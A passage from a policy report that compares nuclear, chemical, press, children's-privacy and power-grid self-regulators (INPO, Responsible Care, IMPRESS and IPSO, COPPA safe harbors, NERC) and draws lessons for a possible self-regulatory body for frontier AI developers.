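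Researchers couldn't compare INPO's members with similar companies that hadn't joined, because there were none. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this is common in industries with few companies, because almost all of them adopt a programme at once. A successful AI body would have the same problem. It could reduce the problem by recording members' security failures and incidents before its rules take effect, or by introducing the rules at different companies at different times.

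In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest account of INPO, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and judged self-regulation a surprising success. Interviews are a good way to learn how pressure on a chief executive works, but they can't show how many accidents would have happened without it. The book also came out eight years before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse.

### Why INPO keeps its evaluations secret

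INPO doesn't publish its evaluations or grades, and when it shares a lesson it usually leaves out the plant's name. The argument for secrecy is that people are more candid in private. An operator is more likely to admit a mistake to a visitor who won't repeat it to a newspaper or a lawyer, and a visitor from another company can criticize colleagues more bluntly.

The confidentiality that makes this candour possible also keeps safety information from the public. People who lived near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing in early 1986 that the plant had the lowest possible grade. After the shutdown, Pennsylvania's governor spent months asking for information and in September 1988 ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files. The company appealed, and the state got access to confidential material only in February 1989, almost two years after the shutdown, under an agreement with the company.

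Giving documents to a government agency doesn't necessarily make them public either. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on plant events from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. An AI company could make the same argument about any information it voluntarily gave a government.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing whether the grades predict accidents. A compromise would be to publish the grades and keep the interviews and field notes private. Evaluators might then hesitate to give a plant the worst grade, and owners would certainly argue harder about it. But showing the grades only to chief executives and insurers wasn't enough to fix the problems at Peach Bottom. If the grades had been public, neighbours, customers and legislators could have added to the pressure.

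### Responsible Care's early codes

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to polls that King and Lenox cite, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, accidents, transport and emergency planning. The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for their results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

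Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had not expelled any by the time of King and Lenox's study.

Members of the chemical industry association had promised to make their environmental and safety policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group tested this promise in 1992 by calling 192 of the members' plants with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these reviewers did not audit plants or look for violations of regulations.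 When the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

### Did members pollute less?

Responsible Care is easier to study than INPO because many chemical companies never joined and because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

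Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than similar companies that didn't. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly relative to their part of the industry. The gap was fairly small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. In a second, more striking comparison, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than two.

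The finding is less certain than its fame suggests. Companies that joined may have differed in ways that would have slowed their improvement anyway. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still looked slightly worse on the first measure, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. That version of the test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look worse. King and Lenox also had to estimate plants' earlier sizes partly from production figures that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

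In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins. A company decides on membership for all its plants together. If local pressure forces it to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper. If it then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The economists used such influences on membership to compare members' plants with equivalent plants outside the programme. They had data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001.

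They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread easily between plants of the same company, which is questionable for a programme meant to spread good practice. The size of the effect is also doubtful. The earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

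The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from accident data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. A different method, which paired members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave an estimate of only 0.66, or a cut of about 15% on the same baseline. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

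The same companies might have fewer accidents but more pollution because an explosion wrecks their own equipment and injures their own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies will more readily follow rules that stop rivals stealing their models than rules that mainly protect strangers.

### Certification and the security code

When Lenox presented further critical research in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). That year the association also approved a wider requirement, under which every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor from 2005 and renew it every three years. According to a federal report that King cites on the Tuck School of Business site, his research with Lenox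 directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Later studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest benefit. Still, these results give little reason to expect audits alone to fix a weak programme.

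The most likely reason is that the auditors checked a company's management system, meaning its procedures for planning, acting, checking and correcting, rather than its emissions. A company can have excellent procedures and still emit as much as before. An AI audit would have the same weakness if it checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework.

There may also have been less room left to reduce accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that even membership of the programme made no significant difference to accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the early benefits had faded or that other companies had caught up. A 1992 federal safety standard applied to both members and non-members, which would have narrowed the gap between them.

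The association adopted its security code in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears that terrorists would strike chemical plants. Companies had to rank their sites by risk, assess how vulnerable each one was and improve its defences. Outsiders such as local emergency services then confirmed that the company had made its planned improvements. They didn't have to judge whether the assessment was sound or the improvements were sufficient, so a company that overlooked a weakness could still pass. The certification studies measured emissions and accidents, not security, so they can't show whether the code helped. The code didn't bind companies outside the association, and in 2006 Congress authorised federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants.

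### Why the results differed

The comparison isn't quite fair to Responsible Care, because researchers could evaluate its members against non-members but could not do the same for INPO. Still, INPO got two executives removed from their jobs, and Responsible Care's record shows nothing similar.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
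| Members | 27 in one NRC count | 130 to 160 in King and Lenox's data | A handful |
| Inspections | Visits by experienced operators, with grades | No independent certification until 2005 | Possible by contract |
| Insurance | Insurers use INPO's work | Not part of the programme | No comparable link |
| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Mostly fines and safety rules | No American operating licence to suspend |

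Rees took his title from the shared fate of nuclear companies. Each is a hostage to the worst one, or in the words of an NRC report, all of them "are affected by the action of any one". American law also makes reactor owners help pay compensation if another owner's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Shared fate can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies shared a reputation too, but the threat to them was milder. People angry about a chemical leak still need chemicals, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct.

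Frontier developers share a reputation too, but they compete much harder than nuclear companies did in the 1980s. Most electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching each other to run reactors well. An AI developer may lose an advantage by sharing a safety technique or slowing down to follow a rule.

INPO probably benefited from having few members. A chief executive can't go unnoticed among 27 companies, and each company can see that its own conduct matters. The group of frontier AI developers is easily small enough too, at least for now. But a small membership doesn't guarantee that companies will respond to peer pressure, since Philadelphia Electric ignored its peers for two years.

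Inspections look like a stronger explanation. INPO sent people who knew how to run a reactor to watch the work and report to the chief executive, whereas members of Responsible Care graded themselves. Certification later failed to show results, which suggests that the content of an inspection matters more than its independence. Inspections are the easiest part of INPO for AI companies to copy, but a visiting engineer from a rival laboratory would see trade secrets, so the body would have to employ its own inspectors or hire outside ones.

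There is limited evidence on the effect of insurance. Devanney thinks access to insurance explains much of INPO's influence, and it may well explain why no members leave. At Peach Bottom, though, the insurer's right to see INPO's evaluations did not get problems fixed promptly. AI developers do not have to pay for each other's accidents and can operate without an insurer approving their safety practices.

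The remaining explanation is the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox think it was probably decisive. The Peach Bottom case supports their view, because one NRC order achieved more there than years of private criticism. Chemical companies also had federal regulators, but none could withdraw permission to operate as easily.

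The NRC wasn't always a strong regulator, however. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, some of which the agency had marked as resolved as long ago as 1978. Together with Davis-Besse, these findings suggest that INPO needed a regulator that could impose an enormous cost when it acted, even if it didn't catch everything. American AI developers have no regulator with that power over their models, and of the five conditions this is the hardest for the companies to create themselves.

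A backstop can also weaken because the private body is doing well. Nieh has defended plans to reduce the NRC's plant inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. If the NRC inspects less because of INPO, and companies listen to INPO because of the NRC, both could become less effective without anyone noticing.

New reactor companies will show how much of INPO's authority still depends on the regulator. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Many newcomers have never built a reactor and see INPO as red tape. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. AI start-ups have even less reason to join a voluntary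 body early, since they don't need a licence to begin.

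## Written tests for self-regulators: British newspapers and American children's privacy

INPO and Responsible Care did not need approval from anyone outside the nuclear or chemical industry before they began work. Another way to set up self-regulation is to publish a list of requirements for private regulators and have an outsider check each candidate against it. Britain adopted such a test for newspaper regulators in 2013, and the United States has had one for regulators of children's websites since 2000. FINRA also had to meet written conditions, but brokers have to belong to it, whereas newspapers and websites can choose whether to join a regulator.

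### Why Britain wrote a test

In July 2011 the British government announced a public inquiry into the press, after reports that a Sunday tabloid had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The judge in charge, Lord Justice Leveson, reported in November 2012. Newspapers already had their own complaints body, the Press Complaints Commission. According to Inforrm (2013), a media law blog, Leveson found that in practice the commission belonged to the industry, did not act as a regulator and gave the public no effective remedies.

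Leveson still recommended self-regulation. He wanted newspapers to set up an independent body, which a separate organisation would certify without regulating the press itself. The government decided to create the certifier by royal charter, a formal grant from the monarch. The newspapers petitioned for a charter of their own, but a committee of ministers turned it down as contrary to government policy, according to the UK government's *Recommendation on PressBoF petition for Royal Charter*. Gibbon writes in *Royal charter signed off* that some of the biggest papers then sought a last-minute injunction to stop the Queen approving the official version. They failed, and she approved it on 30 October 2013.

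The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) created the Press Recognition Panel. Its board cannot include ministers, members of the House of Commons, news publishers or anyone who has ever edited a newspaper. An independent committee chose the first members, and the board now chooses new ones, subject to an outside check that the process was fair. Amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in each House of Parliament and the board's unanimous agreement.

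### What the Panel checks

The Charter has 29 criteria for a press regulator. The most important for other industries are these:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Appointments | A nominating panel with a substantial majority from outside the press picks the board, which has no serving editors and a majority independent of the press |
| Money | The industry and the board agree funding for four or five years at a time, and the board certifies that the budget is adequate |
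| Rules | The board has the final say over the code of standards, though editors can advise |
| Investigations | The board can start one without a complaint, and members must cooperate |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 1% of a publication's turnover, with a maximum of £1 million |
| Reports from members | Members tell the board when they have failed to comply and what they did about it |
| Whistleblowers | A hotline for people who feel pressed to break the code |
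| Publication | Complaints and their outcomes for each newspaper, and a summary of every investigation |

Long funding agreements make it harder for newspapers to punish the regulator for an unwelcome decision by cutting its budget the next year. An AI body could easily copy this rule, which would be simpler than Thomas's proposed charge on suppliers of computing power. The publication rule requires much more disclosure than INPO does, since INPO keeps its grades secret. The rule that a press regulator must not have the power to stop anyone publishing anything suits AI less well, because an AI body might well need the power to delay a dangerous model.

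Many of the criteria require only that a regulator have certain powers, so one that never used them could still meet those criteria. The Charter partly addresses this by requiring the Panel to consider whether the regulator is effective and its powers credible.

The Panel reviews a recognised regulator after two years and then every three years. It can withdraw recognition on three months' notice if the regulator no longer meets the criteria, or if the Panel has too little information to judge whether it does. A regulator therefore can't protect itself by keeping poor records. For the latest review, the Panel examined a sample of case files and asked the public for evidence, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

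### IMPRESS applied and IPSO did not

Most large newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry launched in 2014. IPSO has never sought recognition. In June 2015 the Panel had £3 million of public money, eight staff and no applicants (Ponsford, 2015, *It has funding of £3m, eight staff*).

The Press Recognition Panel finally recognised a regulator, IMPRESS, in October 2016. IMPRESS then covered about 40 specialist and local publishers, according to Press Gazette. In libel and privacy cases, recognition protected its members from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. It also promised them protection from paying an opponent's legal costs. These benefits were probably worth most to small publishers, because a single lawsuit could close them. IMPRESS relied on money from charities linked to Max Mosley, a wealthy privacy campaigner.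 This funding led critics to question its independence, but it also let IMPRESS operate without the big newspapers' fees. The newspapers' trade association asked a court to quash the recognition and lost.

IMPRESS passed its third review in 2025. The Panel has little financial reason to be lenient, because the Charter requires a regulator to pay its fees whether it passes or fails. But IMPRESS is the only regulator the Panel recognises, so withdrawing that recognition would leave the Panel with none to review.

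The large newspapers objected that recognition meant state involvement. IPSO's members thought a panel set up by politicians would set a precedent for state regulation, according to The Independent. Critics also feared that a later government could let the Panel demand tighter rules and harsher penalties, according to a law textbook from Oxford University Press. Cathcart (2014), in *Three key reasons why the Royal Charter is better for journalists*, replied that governments could not influence the system's policy, funding or appointments under any circumstances.

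Cathcart is mostly right about appointments but overstates the point about money. The Treasury paid for the Panel's first three years, and if a lawsuit leaves the Panel short, the Treasury decides how much more it needs. The two-thirds rule is a real obstacle to meddling, though Parliament could bypass it with an ordinary law. Still, the criteria contain little about what newspapers may print. They require a code covering accuracy, privacy and the treatment of people in the news, and leave its wording to the regulator.

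### The incentive that never took effect

The objection was much stronger against section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which was supposed to give newspapers a reason to join a recognised regulator. A publisher outside one would usually have had to pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. Suppose a politician sued over a true story and lost, after each side had spent £500,000 on lawyers. The newspaper would normally recover most of its costs from the politician, but under section 40 it would probably have had to pay the whole £1 million.

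Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, told the House of Lords that this was an attempt to "hold a gun to the head" of the press, according to his website. Section 40 could take effect only if a minister brought it into force, and no minister did. The UK government eventually promised to repeal it because it might discourage reporting, according to its *Media Bill supporting documents*. Parliament repealed it in the *Media Act 2024*, with effect from 24 July that year.

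Publishers outside a recognised regulator still risk exemplary damages, but that hasn't persuaded IPSO to apply for recognition. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026), the Panel was still asking the public in late 2025, twelve years after the Charter, what encouraged publishers to take part or discouraged them from doing so.

The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) criticises IPSO for never having fined a publisher or launched a standards investigation. It also says that fewer than 1% of the complaints IPSO recorded in each of the last three years ended with an upheld decision at a hearing. The Panel isn't neutral, since it wants newspapers to leave IPSO or reform it. The 1% figure is also less damning than it sounds, because it counts every recorded complaint, however weak. It is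 harder to explain why a regulator of most of the national press has found nothing worth a fine since 2014. Without fines, the penalty in Becker's terms has been close to zero.

The Panel said in 2025 that IPSO did not meet the criteria, but this was an opinion and not a ruling, because the Panel can only rule on a regulator that applies, and IPSO has not. It is therefore still unknown whether IPSO would pass the test. An AI body could likewise ignore a government's test, even an excellent one.

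The Panel now proposes a different incentive. British online safety law gives "recognised news publishers" legal privileges, and the government is considering whether online platforms should make trustworthy news easier to find. The Panel would reserve the privileges and any such prominence for publishers that belong to a recognised regulator. Newspapers would find it harder to describe this as coercive than section 40, although losing a privilege they already have would still feel like a punishment.

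### A safe harbor for children's websites

The American scheme has a better incentive. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13 or that knowingly collect their personal information. They usually need a parent's consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the law against every company it covers, whether or not the company belongs to a self-regulatory programme.

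Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), a company that follows the guidelines of an approved "safe harbor" programme counts as complying with the main parts of the rule. The agency also considers membership when it decides whether to investigate. The FTC explained in 2012 that, in most circumstances, a member faces the programme's own discipline instead of formal FTC action. The company has to protect children's privacy anyway, so joining adds little beyond the fee and the checks, whereas a newspaper that joins IMPRESS takes on obligations it could otherwise avoid. The American approach would work for AI only where the law already requires something of developers, because a company with no legal duties gains nothing from being treated as compliant.

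To win approval, a programme must submit its guidelines, compare them with each relevant provision of the rule, and explain how it will assess members. The FTC asks the public to comment, must decide within 180 days, and must approve any later changes. The guidelines must give children substantially the same protection as the rule, or more, and the programme must review every member's practices at least once a year.

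The requirement for discipline is fairly loose. A programme can satisfy it by publishing the action it takes against members, compensating consumers, having violators make voluntary payments to the Treasury, referring repeat offenders to the FTC, or doing anything else that is equally effective.

The American rule has no equivalent of the Charter's detailed criteria on boards and budgets. Programmes depend on fees from the companies they check, and a company that finds one too strict can move to another, which gives programmes an incentive to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark's proposed market of licensed AI regulators would create the same incentive.

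### Two programmes that neglected their checks

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met privacy standards, including COPPA's. It told the public that it rechecked every company each year. The FTC alleged in November 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not make its clients stop describing it as a non-profit.

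The complaint covered all of TRUSTe's privacy seals, so it doesn't show how many children's websites went unchecked. But it illustrates how easily a regulator can neglect its duties without its customers objecting. A company that avoided its yearly check had no reason to complain, and a parent who looked at the seal couldn't tell that the check hadn't happened.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March 2015, also required TRUSTe to report in more detail each year on its children's programme and to keep the programme's records for ten years. TRUSTe remained an approved programme. Further failures could have cost it much more, since each violation of the order carried a penalty of up to $16,000.

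The FTC went further with Aristotle, whose programme it had approved in 2012. Early in 2021 it warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. After an inadequate reply, FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and the FTC announced its removal on 4 August, according to Millar and Marshall (2021). The FTC said it was the first removal since the rule took effect two decades earlier. Because Aristotle had already withdrawn, the commissioners did not have to rule on what it had done wrong.

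Aristotle's members lost their favourable treatment but could apply to any of the six remaining programmes. The SEC can't threaten FINRA nearly as credibly. Having several private regulators makes it easier to close a bad one, but also lets companies look for the most lenient.

Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in letting companies fund the organisations that police them. That conflict persists after a programme wins approval, so a single check at the start isn't enough.

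### What the FTC changed in 2025

In April 2025 the FTC amended the rule to monitor the programmes more closely. Each programme had until 21 July to publish a list of its members and must now update it every six months. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates video games and runs one of the programmes, worried that parents would take a company's name on the list as approval of all its products. The FTC therefore requires programmes to list each certified website or service, and to say so if they have certified an app for only one operating system. An AI body would need to be at least as specific, since a developer could replace a certified model within months.

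Programmes must also give the FTC more information in their yearly reports:

- the names of current members and of any that have left;
- copies of complaints that members broke the guidelines;
- each disciplinary action and how the programme decides when to discipline;
- a description of its business, including any extra services it sells to members.

From 2028 the programmes must also report every three years on the technology they use to assess companies. A programme that relied on reading privacy policies, for example, might miss an app secretly sending a child's location to an advertiser.

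The amendments also strengthened the security duty. A company must now have a written security programme, name someone to coordinate it, assess the risks at least once a year and regularly test its safeguards. The safe harbor programmes must review members' security as well as their privacy practices. One programme, kidSAFE, objected that reviewing security was beyond its competence and would force it to raise its fees. The FTC replied that small companies would be cheaper to review and that another programme already did such work. This addresses the objection about cost better than the one about competence. A body that assessed how AI developers protect model weights would need far more expertise than a privacy programme does.

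The FTC refused to make programmes publish their assessments of individual companies. It argued that these may contain confidential information, and that publicity might discourage assessors from pointing out problems. INPO's argument for secrecy is similar, but here the government has a right to see the documents. The FTC also decided that programmes needn't report a problem that a member fixes promptly without being disciplined, so the reports may make members look better than they are.

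The FTC also added no rules on conflicts of interest. One commenter complained that programmes may sell compliance advice to the companies they assess, and another said that every programme wants more members. The FTC thought better reporting would be enough.

The yearly reports contain only a combined summary of the assessments, which a programme could write without having assessed everyone. But programmes must keep the individual results for at least three years and give them to the FTC on request. The FTC could now catch a programme that skips assessments, as TRUSTe did, by choosing names from the public list and asking for the latest assessment of each.

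## NERC: cybersecurity rules for the North American power grid

Companies that run the American power grid could once choose whether to accept self-regulation, as British newspapers still can, but Congress made it mandatory after a huge blackout. They must now obey the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for keeping the grid running. Google has cited NERC as a model for AI. NERC's cybersecurity rules are probably the closest match for the security duties of an AI body, since power companies also have to keep out hackers working for foreign governments.

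### From guidelines to law

The industry set up NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. For decades it published guidelines that nobody could enforce. Free riding was especially dangerous because power companies' networks are physically connected, so one company's mistake can cut off another's customers. The *National Electricity Reliability Act*, a 2001 bill in the U.S. Congress, proposed to address the problem with an "electric reliability organization" under federal oversight. The bill didn't pass, and Congress didn't act until much later.

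On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees while a software fault silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's guidelines. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

Section 215, as set out in the U.S. Code, lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid must obey those standards, even if it leaves NERC. FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) gives the detailed procedure, and FERC certified NERC in July 2006.

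Section 215 is stricter about independence than the law behind FINRA. NERC must be independent of the companies it regulates, though they get fair representation in choosing its directors. It must also spread its costs fairly among electricity users, so a utility that objects to its decisions has little influence over its budget.

FERC has more power over penalties than the SEC does. It can review a NERC penalty on its own initiative and modify it, and the law doesn't require the change to be a reduction. It can also fine a company directly. If FERC does nothing, NERC's penalty stands.

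### How NERC writes a standard

A team of specialists, mostly from power companies, usually writes the first draft and publishes it for comment. The industry then votes in groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. Under NERC's long-standing rules, a draft needs two-thirds support, weighted across the groups so that the biggest can't decide alone. NERC's board then adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or return it for more work. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its opinion on how a standard affects competition. This exception is sensible because large companies might otherwise write standards that only they could afford.

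FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject but can't write one itself, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. This limit on FERC leaves the drafting to people who know the equipment, but they may weaken or delay something FERC wants. NERC's rules reduce this risk by letting its board adopt a standard that FERC has ordered even if the industry votes it down.

The response to the SolarWinds hack shows how long the process can take. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which many large organisations used. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards focused on the edge of a company's network, so an intruder who got past it might move around inside undetected. FERC ordered NERC to require monitoring inside the network (RTO Insider, *FERC Orders Internal Cyber Monitoring in Response to SolarWinds Hack*).

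| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Investigators discover the hack |
| January 2023 | FERC orders a standard |
| June 2024 | NERC submits CIP-015-1 |
| June 2025 | FERC approves it but orders NERC to cover more systems |
| June 2026 | NERC's board adopts the wider version, CIP-015-2 |
| August 2026 | FERC approves the wider version |
| 2028 | First companies must comply with CIP-015-1 |
| 2030 | Deadline for many of the others |

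Companies cast 251 votes on the wider version, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved that version in a short letter that nobody contested, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

The first deadline will come nearly eight years after the hack, but the industry spent only about a year and a half of that time drafting and voting on the first version. FERC waited two years before it ordered anything. Companies then got about three years to comply, and many got another two, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. NERC can also work much faster. After gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a physical security standard, and it met the deadline.

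### What the standards require

The CIP standards date from 2008, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. There are now more than a dozen.

| Function | Main standards | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying assets | CIP-002 | Rate systems as high, medium or low impact |
| Controlling access | CIP-004, 005 and 006 | Cut off a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours |
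| Maintenance and monitoring | CIP-007, 010 and 015 | Install security patches and record events |
| Incident reporting | CIP-008 | Report a serious attack within an hour of identifying it |
| Recovery | CIP-009 | Test the recovery plan at least every 15 months |
| Suppliers | CIP-013 | Assess security risks before buying equipment |

The classification determines how many of the other requirements apply. Large control centres are high impact. A power station is usually medium impact if it can generate at least 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and most smaller ones are low impact. Companies with only low-impact systems are exempt from many of the duties in the table. Proposals for AI security levels similarly would require stronger security from developers whose models would be more dangerous if stolen.

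The rule on security patches in CIP-007 sets deadlines that an auditor can check. A company with medium- or high-impact systems must look for new patches at least once every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. If a supplier releases a patch on 1 March, just after the company's last check, the company could assess it on 5 April and install it on 10 May without breaking the rule.

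An auditor would choose a sample of the company's systems and ask for records of both steps. A dated assessment would be enough for the first step, and a report from the patching software showing the installation date would be enough for the second. If the company wrote a plan instead of installing the patch, the auditor would want proof that it had carried out the plan on time.

ACUS found clear, objective rules like this one in effective programmes. But the company in the example would still comply after leaving a known weakness open for 70 days. An AI body that copied the rule would need a much shorter deadline for its members' most sensitive systems.

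### Audits, self-reports and penalties

NERC leaves most inspections to six regional bodies. Its rules have long called for audits at least every three years for companies that direct the flow of power, and less often for others, depending on the risk they pose. The regional bodies can also make spot checks, and NERC expects companies to report their own violations, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019). FERC runs a few audits itself. Its staff interview people at several levels of the company and watch them operate their equipment, according to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*.

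The regional bodies base a penalty on how much the broken requirement matters and how badly the company broke it. They then adjust the amount for the company's record, its cooperation and whether it reported the violation itself. Section 215 also requires them to consider the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but companies rarely pay close to that, and many minor violations bring no penalty.

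Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports leniency towards a company that comes forward, but NERC's regional bodies can also be lenient when the justification is less obvious. White & Case describe a Texas case in which an unnamed company had been violating the standard on classifying assets since July 2016 and was still working on a final list when the case reached FERC in 2019. The regional body imposed no penalty, partly because it found no relevant earlier violations, and FERC chose not to review the decision.

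### The $10 million penalty

On 25 January 2019 NERC published a settlement in which a group of unnamed power companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations going back to 2015. Sobczak and Behr (2019) reported in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* that, according to several industry sources, the companies belonged to Duke Energy, which served more than seven million electricity customers. Duke declined to comment.

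The file ran to 765 pages. The companies had kept inaccurate inventories of their systems, made changes without following their own procedures and failed to give yearly security training. They had also patched systems improperly and handled laptops carelessly. The companies reported some of the violations themselves, and routine audits found others. None had caused a power cut, but NERC judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid.

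NERC blamed the companies' managers for a lack of support and accountability, and found that security and compliance had become disconnected. Earl Shockley, a consultant and former regulator, called the approach "ad hoc, informal, inconsistent, chaotic". The companies promised to involve senior executives more closely, create a central department to oversee compliance and hold yearly drills.

The fine was more than triple the previous record of $2.7 million, but it came to only about $79,000 per violation and less than four hours of Duke's 2018 revenue. In Becker's terms, the money alone seems unlikely to deter a company that size. The overhaul and the bad publicity probably hurt more, and there would have been much less publicity if journalists hadn't found out Duke's name.

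Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility, received the earlier record fine for a violation that auditors had missed. Sobczak and Behr's sources said that PG&E had left sensitive grid diagrams exposed on the internet for ten weeks in 2016, until a friendly hacker warned the company.

### Should NERC name violators?

NERC used to publish its cybersecurity penalties with the companies' names blacked out. Michael Mabee, who campaigns for better grid security, filed a freedom-of-information request asking FERC to name one of the penalized companies. FERC refused at first, but on appeal in August 2018 it identified the company as PG&E. Mabee (2019) argued that the press coverage and public comments on the case showed a legitimate public interest in knowing who had broken the rules. Secrecy also protects a company from outside pressure, as it did at Peach Bottom.

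The main argument against naming violators is that it helps attackers choose targets. In the $10 million case, NERC was concerned that Duke might find further gaps in its defences during the overhaul. The company's name could then help an attacker even if NERC kept every technical detail secret.

In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC (2019) proposed in a joint white paper to publish the violator's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty. The details of the violation and the repairs would go in a confidential attachment. FERC added that this would make accidental leaks less likely, since staff would no longer have to black out sensitive passages in a long document. But three weeks later FERC (2019) turned down Mabee's request for the names in ten other cases, including the $10 million one.

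Tyson Slocum, of the consumer group Public Citizen, pointed out that there had been no reported rise in attacks on Duke or PG&E after the press named them, according to Utility Dive. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies and utilities don't announce every attempted attack. Still, one of the country's largest utilities is an obvious target even without a penalty notice. Naming a small, obscure one could be riskier.

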